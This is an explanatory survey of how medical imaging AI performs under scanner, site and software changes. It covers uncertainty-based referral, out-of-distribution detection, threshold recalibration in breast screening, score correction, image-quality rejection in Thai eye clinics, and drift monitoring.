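In an invented example, a classifier mislabels three of ten images from a familiar scanner. When a researcher ranks the images by the classifier's confidence, from highest to lowest, the errors are in places 7, 9 and 10. The classifier also mislabels three of ten images from a new scanner, but those errors are in places 1, 3 and 6.

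| Images referred | Errors kept, familiar scanner | Accuracy on the rest | Errors kept, new scanner | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 70% | 3 of 10 | 70% |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 87.5% | 3 of 8 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 6 | 0 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Referral doesn't create errors, even when the curve falls. The classifier makes the same three errors on the new scanner whether the clinician reads four images or none. But the clinician has spent time on four images that the classifier got right, whereas four images chosen at random would have included 1.2 errors on average. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses "generalized risk", the share of all images that the classifier both keeps and gets wrong. For the new scanner in this example, generalized risk is still 30% after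 four referrals and falls to 20% after six.

Referring uncertain cases to a clinician can catch errors that a detector misses. In the earlier worked example, a new device added 1.5 to the one feature that mattered, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged only about 6% of the new images. Suppose the classifier instead refers every image whose predicted probability of disease is between about 2% and 98%. It would refer 16% of images from the old device and 32% from the new one. Unflagged errors on the new device would fall from about 15 per 100 images to about 3, because most of the misclassified healthy people score only just above the threshold.

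Referral works here only because the shift is moderate. If the device added 4, healthy people would have the readings that people with the disease used to have. The classifier would confidently label 84% of healthy people as diseased, so those errors would not be referred to a clinician.

### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays

Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) found confident errors of this kind in real data in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*. They trained networks on photographs from the United States (EyePACS) to recognise diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and tested them on photographs from India (APTOS). They measured uncertainty using entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability of disease is 50% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%.

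The referral curves rose on the American photographs. On the Indian photographs, the first network's ROC-AUC fell from 0.94 with no referral to 0.91 after referring half of them and 0.82 after referring 70%. Across their experiments, Srivastava and colleagues report drops of up to about 50% at referral rates above 70%. The largest drops matter less in practice because few clinics would want software that refers that many cases, but one Bayesian network's performance was already declining steeply at referral rates just above 10%.

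The cause was a group of healthy people whom the network confidently labelled as diseased. It was more confident about some of them than about any healthy person it classified correctly. As the referral rate rose, the network referred the healthy people it had classified correctly to a clinician and kept these errors.

Accuracy fell much less than ROC-AUC, probably because the errors were a small share of the photographs the network kept. Suppose it keeps photographs of 90 diseased people and 10 healthy ones, and scores five of the healthy ones as high as the diseased. Accuracy is 95%, but ROC-AUC is only 0.75.

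The next table shows results on the Indian photographs for a second type of network. The averages cover referral rates from 0% to 95%.

| Method | ROC-AUC, no referral | ROC-AUC, average | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary referral | 0.951 | 0.868 | 87.8% | 91.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.961 | 0.870 | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| Split referral | 0.951 | 0.964 | 87.8% | 94.4% |
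| Domain-adversarial training | 0.949 | 0.979 | 88.7% | 96.0% |

Even ordinary referral raised average accuracy on the new photographs. Monte Carlo dropout, a simple Bayesian method, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the predictions. It barely reduced the fall in ROC-AUC.

Split referral ranks the "diseased" and "healthy" answers separately and refers the same share of each, so it still refers some cases with a given answer even when the model is overconfident in that answer. Srivastava and colleagues prove that accuracy then rises with the referral rate if a higher predicted probability always goes with a higher true chance of disease. The method needs a batch of new images to set the two cut-offs, but no diagnoses from the new site.

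Domain-adversarial training uses unlabelled images from the new source to make the network learn features that don't reveal where an image came from. It did best on the Indian photographs but lowered average ROC-AUC on the American ones from 0.931 to 0.900.

Srivastava and colleagues also trained networks on CheXpert chest X-rays and tested them on another collection, ChestX-ray14. The curves did not rise steadily for three of the five conditions. On average across all five, ordinary referral still raised ROC-AUC from 0.82 to 0.84, and split referral raised it to 0.88.

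Neither experiment isolates the effect of the equipment. The two sets of retinal photographs differ in cameras, image quality, patients and the patients' other illnesses. In the X-rays, the share of positive labels fell from 46–59% to 2–12%, and the method of extracting labels from radiologists' reports also changed.

### Silent failures by kind of shift

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested nine ways of scoring confidence on four tasks, separating several kinds of shift. They reported the error rate on the cases the classifier kept, averaged over all referral rates. The table gives this error rate for softmax confidence, the simplest of the nine.

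| Task | No shift | Simulated corruption | Different source or batch | Unfamiliar form of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7% | 8.2% | not tested | 12.1% |

The corruptions were blur, noise, distortion and changes in brightness. The fourth column is closest to a near shift. Its chest X-rays came from a collection that Bungert and colleagues left out of training, and its skin lesion images came from a different clinic. In both tasks, the average error rate rose by about half. For microscopy, the shift was a new batch of images, and the average error rate was 2.4 times as high.

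The largest increase came from lesions of an unfamiliar type. Bungert and colleagues left two types out of the skin training data, one benign and one that they counted as malignant. On those types, the average error rate was close to that of a coin toss. They did far more harm than a change of clinic, although they are not quite new-class inputs, because either "benign" or "malignant" is still the correct answer for each lesion.

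The very low error rates for skin lesions may partly reflect the mix of cases, if nearly all the lesions are benign. The measure also combines the classifier's accuracy with how well it ranks its errors, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the referral curve fell.

None of the more elaborate scores was consistently better than softmax confidence, although adding Monte Carlo dropout generally improved softmax confidence. One method beat all the others on skin images from a New York cancer centre but fell behind on images from a Barcelona hospital, so a hospital can't assume that a score that worked elsewhere will work on its own images.

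### Scores that catch errors and scores that catch new classes

In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024), Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava tested similar scores on breast and bowel tissue. They argue that a detector should flag every input from a new class, but that when the class is familiar and only the image's appearance has changed, it should flag only the cases the classifier gets wrong. They measured how well the scores identify those errors with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% if all the errors rank as least certain and 0% if the ranking is no better than chance.

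For one of their networks on bowel tissue, the Mahalanobis detector recognised new tissue types better than softmax confidence did, with a detection AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.86. On corrupted images of familiar types, softmax confidence separated errors from correct answers better, with a rejection ratio of 64% compared with 38%. The ranking also reversed on breast tissue. Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern with ultrasound images.

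The pattern had exceptions, and no score was always best. With some versions of an older network, the Mahalanobis detector was better than softmax confidence at finding errors in breast tissue too. Oh and colleagues simulated the changes in image quality, so the results may not carry over to real scanners.

### Thresholds set on familiar data

A clinic can't choose a referral rate from results for a device it has not yet used, so it normally sets an uncertainty threshold on familiar data and keeps it. A 2023 experiment tested how well such a threshold works when the data change. It compared an ordinary network with three Bayesian ones, all of which used the activity of a tumour's genes to predict where the cancer began. The new samples came from metastases and other collections, and some belonged to cancer types absent from training.

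The researchers chose uncertainty thresholds that gave 97.5% to 99% accuracy on familiar samples. At these thresholds, accuracy on new samples was lower by an average of 9.2% for the ordinary network and 4.3% for the best Bayesian one. Yet all four networks scored between 93.25% and 93.67% on a measure that reflects both accuracy and how well uncertainty distinguishes errors from correct predictions. The Bayesian networks' main advantage was therefore that thresholds chosen on familiar samples worked better on new ones. A further test on small everyday photographs also favoured a Bayesian model, but the researchers tested no medical images.

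Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) studied an uncertainty threshold on tissue slides in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*. Their network distinguishes follicular lymphoma, a cancer, from a harmless enlargement of the lymph node that can look very similar. It measures uncertainty by how much repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout disagree.

When training and test slides came from the same sources, the network classified every remaining slide correctly after the researchers removed the 36% it was least certain about, as if referring them to a clinician. With separate thresholds for the two diagnoses, an idea similar to split referral, they had to remove only 23%.

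They then trained the network only on slides from Toulouse and tested it on slides from Dijon, where a different laboratory had prepared the tissue. ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to between 0.63 and 0.69. A threshold that rejected at most 10% of predictions on Toulouse slides rejected more than half of those on Dijon slides.

The network was no more accurate on the Dijon slides it kept after referral than on the whole test set. Syrykh and colleagues report an accuracy of 63% to 69% in both cases and conclude that certainty did not correlate with accuracy on outside slides. If the network is right on 66 of 100 such slides and the threshold removes 50, about 17 of the remaining 50 answers are still wrong, the same number expected from removing 50 slides at random.

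The uncertainty score therefore helped identify slides from another hospital, but not which answers to trust. The test included only 24 lymphomas from Dijon. Training on slides from both hospitals solved the problem in this study.

### Leaving out part of a scan

Uncertainty was more useful when the problem affected only part of an image. An OCT scan of the retina consists of many slices, and a blink can leave some of them without a visible retina. *Uncertainty-aware multiple-instance learning for reliable classification* (de Vente, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2024) introduced UBIX, a method that reduces the influence of uncertain slices or ignores them. UBIX applies the same principle within a single scan, though it sends no cases to a clinician.

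De Vente and colleagues trained networks on scans from a Heidelberg device to grade age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They tested the networks on scans from two other manufacturers, including 33 Topcon scans with blink artefacts. On those 33 scans, weighted kappa against the correct grades was 0.708 with UBIX, 0.479 for the same networks without UBIX, and 0.084 for a network that processed the whole scan at once.

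Most of the difference between 0.084 and 0.708 therefore came from analysing slices separately and averaging several networks, rather than from UBIX. When de Vente and colleagues changed how the networks normalise their internal values, the networks transferred much better and UBIX added almost nothing overall, though it still helped with a few scans that had rare artefacts.

Unlike referral, UBIX may also ignore a slice because an unusual lesion makes it uncertain, and nobody would then look at that slice. De Vente and colleagues suggest that future versions could alert the user when they exclude too many slices.

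### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) tested a foundation model for retinal photographs. On APTOS, the collection used for training, the model missed no disease in the remaining cases after 73 of 366 were referred to a clinician. When the researchers applied an APTOS-trained version to another collection, DDR, and again referred about 20% of cases, it cleared 519 people who had disease.

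Referral at the same rate did help on DDR when the model had been adapted to that dataset, cutting missed cases from 129 to 72. According to the paper, the APTOS-trained model ranked the DDR cases poorly, so correcting its probabilities would not have been enough.

Results on tissue slides depended on the method. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used Camelyon17 slides from two hospitals, one with a Philips scanner and the other with a Hamamatsu. Accuracy rose with the referral rate for CreDRO, the method the paper proposes, but fell for CreDE, an earlier method. Referring more cases can therefore raise accuracy after a change of hospital and scanner, but a clinic would need correct diagnoses for some of its own slides to know whether it does.

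*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a 2026 paper on images of the throat and digestive tract, reports that withholding uncertain answers helped on both familiar and shifted data. The paper used a difference in image resolution as a stand-in for a change of device, so the shift may be milder than one caused by a real device change.

Referral also helps less when a classifier gets nearly everything wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to the images given to a segmentation network, and the Dice score fell from 0.764 to 0.186. Uncertainty still distinguished wrong pixels from right ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.655, but so few pixels were right that referring the uncertain ones helped little. The paper recommends flagging whole images in such cases.

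Some researchers train a network to select which cases to refer. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested this on retinal photographs for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. One such network learned to refer mostly people with the disease, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Even on familiar data, these referrals lowered its balanced accuracy on the remaining cases, while referring cases by several ordinary uncertainty scores raised it.

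### What referral costs in clinicians' time

These experiments mostly report the added workload for clinicians as the share of cases referred, not in minutes. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, points out that reporting only the improved accuracy after referral leaves out this workload. How clinicians act on referred cases is also uncertain, and *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* leaves that question to future research.

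The number of referrals per error caught is a useful first measure. In a chest X-ray test in *SpatialUQ* (2026), clinicians would have to read 1,091 images, or 4.3% of the total, to catch 640 errors. That is only 1.7 images per error caught, but clinicians would miss about 90% of the errors. Referring 30% of the images raised ROC-AUC on the rest only from 0.808 to 0.817.

Catching most failures can require staff to review far more cases. *SCOUT* (2026) describes software that finds the tissue on a slide before another program analyses it. The software flagged 31.4% of slides for review and caught 61.9% of the groups of slides with a failure. It missed failures in 11 of 113 groups, while random flagging missed them in 16 on average. A stricter setting reduced this to 3 groups but would have required staff to review 69% of all groups.

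A change of hospital or device can also increase clinicians' workload without warning. Suppose a laboratory processes 200 slides a day, the threshold refers 10% of familiar slides to a pathologist, and each referred slide takes three minutes to review. The pathologist then spends an hour a day on referrals. If the threshold refers half of the slides after a change of supplier, as Syrykh and colleagues' threshold did for slides from Dijon, the pathologist needs five hours. Judging by their experiment, the extra work would not make the other 100 diagnoses any more reliable.

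## Clinical services where the equipment or setting changed

Unlike a researcher who swaps scanners in an experiment, staff in a working service may not realize that a routine software update or a poorly lit room has changed the images the AI receives. In a Scottish breast-screening service, an update to the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women that a commercial AI program would have called back for further tests. In Thai clinics, an eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, and patients had to see a specialist elsewhere.

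Only the Thai system was in live use, with results that affected patients. The Scottish researchers ran the AI on stored mammograms. In London, a Google program processed new mammograms as they arrived, but its results did not affect anyone's care.

### A software update in Scottish breast screening

British breast screening services invite women every three years, and two readers examine each set of mammograms. The recall rate is the share of women they call back for further tests. A 2023 evaluation tested whether Mia, a program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, could do the work of a reader. It used mammograms from 55,916 women screened in the Grampian region between 2016 and 2019, all taken on five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

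At the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Mia's ROC-AUC was 0.95, so the problem was mainly the threshold, as with the invented stethoscope.

Kheiron then set a higher threshold using some of the Scottish data. When the researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold, they found a sudden jump on four of the machines, at a different date on each. Records stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an update of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but the monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new.

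The different dates make this stronger evidence than most comparisons between hospitals, because a change in the women attending, or in the time of year, would probably have affected all the machines at once. The human first readers did no worse after the update. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, rose from 85.4% to 87.9%, and their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they cleared, rose from 95.1% to 95.6%. The update contained several image enhancements, and the evaluation does not show which of them affected Mia.

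Kheiron finally set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old one and 0.43 for the new one. Among the 45,444 women whose data had not been used to set the thresholds, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. Of the 303 cancers that screening had found, Mia caught 277, down from 298. Recalibration avoided 16,033 recalls, but Mia missed 21 more cancers, or one for about every 760 recalls avoided. The first human reader had caught 261 of the cancers while recalling only 5.4% of the women, so Mia's recall rate was still more than twice the human reader's.

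Setting the thresholds required sending Kheiron images from 200 women with confirmed cancer and 4,000 whose next screening, three years later, confirmed they were healthy. Few cancer cases had accumulated since the update, so the researchers had to supply 35 more. They expected many screening centres to struggle to gather enough data or to lack the expertise to adjust a threshold themselves.

### Resetting the threshold in London

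In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with Google's mammography program. They ran it silently at 12 sites of two London screening services, on 9,266 women screened between November 2023 and February 2024. The starting thresholds came from mammograms taken around 2016.

After about two weeks, the program's recall rate was more than twice the first reader's at both services. Nobody yet knew the outcomes for all of these women, so Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy. They raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's.

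| Service and threshold | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grampian, preset | 48.3% | 5.4% |
| Grampian, one per software version | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| London service 1, initial | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| London service 1, adjusted | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| London service 2, initial | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| London service 2, adjusted | 10% | 4.7% |

The adjustment met the target at one service but left the other more than 5 points above its first reader. The program ranked cancers equally well on the old and the new mammograms, with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on both when calculated for each breast separately.

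Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes over the eight years, including the introduction of the Selenia Dimensions. An earlier part of the study used stored mammograms from five services. The program recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 imaged on the Dimensions. They call this a doubling, but it is a rise of about 73%. The two machines imaged different women, so the comparison is weaker than the Scottish one. Still, two separately developed programs recalled too many women on the same model of machine.

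The same stored mammograms are also evidence against a general problem with new equipment. The program performed about equally well on images from Hologic, GE and Siemens machines, unlike the models that Hickman and colleagues trained on a single manufacturer's images. Google had trained it on a deliberately broad collection. Sharma and Ng (2023) conclude that AI has potential as an independent reader across screening programmes, makes of equipment and countries, although Ng works for Kheiron. A program that works on several makes of machine can still need a new threshold for a newer model or software version.

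A Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, August 2026), reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers ran a commercial program on 22,673 stored mammograms from three devices and compared one general threshold with a separate threshold for each device. The data included only 130 cancers, about 43 per device. With so few, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a threshold fitted to a single device could depend heavily on chance.

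### Correcting the scores without diagnoses

In London, Google's team moved the threshold until the recall rate looked reasonable. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for Kheiron, automated a similar correction in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. Their method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), keeps the threshold fixed and converts scores from a new scanner to the old scanner's scale.

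UPA requires no diagnoses, only the model's scores on a reference set of images from the familiar scanner and a batch from the new one. For each set, it calculates the share of scores at or below each value, then pairs the values that have the same share. For example, if 90% of scores are at or below 0.40 on the new scanner and at or below 0.25 on the familiar one, UPA converts a new score of 0.40 to 0.25. It uses linear interpolation for scores between the paired values. UPA converts the score of each later image from the new scanner in the same way before the software applies the old threshold.

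Roschewitz and colleagues tested UPA on stored data, using a model whose threshold they had set on Hologic mammograms to make sensitivity equal specificity. They report Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect test scores 1 and a test no better than chance scores 0.

| New scanner | Youden's index before UPA | After UPA |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
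| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

UPA largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three scanners, but the index rose only for the IMS Giotto. On the other two, UPA reduced one kind of error but increased the other. That can still matter, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are not equally harmful. The IMS Giotto images came from Hungary and the rest from the UK, so the index improved only where both the scanner and the women had changed.

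The method needs few images. Four images from each of 250 women were enough to recover the balance on the mammography scanners, and results were close to their best with 500 women from the new scanner and 1,000 from the old one. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from one scanner, which was processing 250 women a week. UPA refitted its conversion every week on the previous two weeks' scores. It adapted quickly, but the first week's images after an update still go through the old conversion, and the batch used for refitting doesn't consist entirely of new images until two weeks after the update.

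One of UPA's two assumptions is that disease is about as common among the new patients as in the reference set, because a change in prevalence can shift the scores in the same way as a new device. If the model recalls 10% of women in the reference set, UPA will make it recall about 10% of any later group. Suppose a screening clinic starts to accept women who have found a lump. More of its patients will have cancer and scores will rise, but UPA will lower the scores until the model again recalls about 10%, and the clinic will miss cancers that the uncorrected model would have caught. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting for it, so that a person can look for other causes.

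UPA's conversion keeps every score in the same order, so it also assumes that the model still ranks patients well on the new device. The mammography models met this condition, but not all models do. Kumar and Blaivas (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, report that ultrasound models trained on one manufacturer's cart-based machines often lose several points of ROC-AUC on handheld devices or another manufacturer's images. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to compensate for moderate drift, but think large changes in how images are made may require retraining.

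### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy every year. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a system that could in principle give a result in under ten minutes with over 90% accuracy.

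Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. They found that it required better images than clinics with limited resources could reliably take. Google had trained the model on high-quality photographs and designed the system to reject any below a certain standard. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

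This quality filter works like an out-of-distribution detector, though it isn't one in the strict sense. It prevented silent failures by giving no diagnosis for the photographs it rejected. But patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people without a car or time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and that the appointments were unnecessary. They also lost time retaking or editing pictures.

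As a rough national estimate, screening 60% of 4.5 million people would mean 2.7 million patients a year. If the system turned away a fifth of them, the country's 200 specialists would have to see 540,000 people because of image quality alone, or 2,700 each. The true number could be lower, because a patient may have several photographs and a nurse may succeed on a second attempt, but the system could still create a lot of work for the specialists whose shortage it was meant to relieve.

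Neither account reports how often the model would have been wrong on the rejected images, so we can't tell whether the filter was too strict. If the model could have read most of them correctly, a lower standard would have avoided many journeys at little risk. If not, the clinics needed better lighting or a model trained on poorer photographs. Google's team considered both improving the model's handling of imperfect images and training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

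A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, also used a system in live care, between December 2018 and March 2020. Retinal specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, but 31.5% of the 7,651 patients in the analysis still needed a referral. The referrals include people with unreadable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

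### Monitoring batches of images

The simplest monitor counts how often the AI gives a positive answer on each machine, which requires no detector. Suppose the AI recalls 11% of women before an update and 30% after it, rates within the ranges for the Scottish machines. An alarm that goes off at 21 or more recalls per 100 women would catch the change in about 98% of batches and raise a false alarm in about 0.3%. One of the busier Scottish machines screens roughly 100 women a week.

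That false-alarm rate holds only if batches differ by chance alone. In London, Kelly and colleagues saw large differences between weeks for both the AI and the human readers, and they warn that this makes drift hard to detect. A real service would need larger batches or a higher limit, and would take longer to notice a small change.

Other monitors compare the images themselves. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) describes two examples from 2024. Kore and colleagues compared features of chest X-rays over time and could detect subtle changes, including some linked to the arrival of COVID-19. In a retrospective simulation of diabetic eye screening, Koch and colleagues trained a classifier to tell new data from old and detected changes in image quality and in patients' other illnesses and demographics.

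Guan and Zhou then tested whether such alarms coincide with a fall in performance. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model that compares a tissue image with short written descriptions, to recognise tumours in Camelyon17 slides. The familiar data came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. The new data came from two other hospitals, one with a Hamamatsu scanner and one with a Philips scanner, with 20 batches of 5,000 small images from each.

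They measured how much each batch differed from the familiar data and divided the result by the normal difference between familiar batches. They also tracked a confidence index, which is 0 if the model gives every image a 50% chance of showing a tumour and 1 if all its probabilities are 0% or 100%.

| Measure | Hamamatsu hospital | Philips hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
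| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in ROC-AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The input monitor would have raised an alarm at both hospitals, but the model's performance fell at only one. The Mahalanobis distance was larger at the other hospital, where performance improved slightly. The model's confidence changed in the same direction as its performance at both hospitals. Guan and Zhou recommend monitoring the inputs for an early warning and the model's confidence for a sign of actual harm.

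The evidence for monitoring confidence is weaker than 40 batches might suggest. The Hamamatsu hospital supplied 34,904 images, so its 20 batches of 5,000 must share many of them. The experiment is closer to a single comparison between two hospitals, using one model. Half the images in every batch showed tumours, but in a real laboratory that share would vary, which alone could change the average confidence. Guan and Zhou don't report a false-alarm rate or estimate how long a laboratory would wait for an alarm.

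A model's confidence can also stay high when it fails. The blood-cell classifiers that Sharma and Tapadiva tested were badly overconfident on data from new sources, and Srivastava and colleagues' network gave high-confidence diagnoses of eye disease to some healthy people. In the worked example, a device that added 4 to the important feature would raise average confidence while making almost half of the model's answers wrong.

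A monitor that examines only the images can't predict harm, because the same change in images can affect two models differently. The change to the Hamamatsu hospital lowered PathGen-CLIP's ROC-AUC by a quarter of a point, but an ordinary network that Roschewitz and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 slides kept a Youden's index of about 0.86 at both the Hamamatsu and the Philips hospital.

Guan and Zhou measured harm with ROC-AUC, which would not detect a threshold failure like the one in Scotland, so a screening service would also have to monitor its recall rate.

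### Late diagnoses and overlapping changes

A recall rate can show within weeks that something has changed, but measuring the harm takes much longer. To judge the Google program on stored mammograms, Kelly and colleagues followed women for up to 39 months to count cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points in a subgroup of women requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, which they equate with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their London run had 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and at that rate it would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. A new machine that images 100 women a week would need three and a half to five years to do that many, and the manufacturer might well update its software in the meantime.

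Other things change while a service waits. In London, the human readers became less inclined to recall women, and cancer was more common after the threshold adjustment than before. The AI may change too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* points out that suppliers regularly update commercial mammography programs. The Scottish researchers could identify the cause of their jump because Mia stayed the same, the machines received the update at different times and the image files recorded the software version. A service that replaced all its machines and updated its AI in the same week could not make such a comparison.

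Published cases probably misrepresent how often these failures happen. Hospitals have little reason to write a paper when they notice a jump in recalls and reset a threshold, and they can't report failures they never look for. Uneventful equipment changes are just as easy to leave unpublished, so the missing cases could make the problem look either rarer or more common than it is. Researchers found the Scottish jump only because they went back through three years of stored mammograms.
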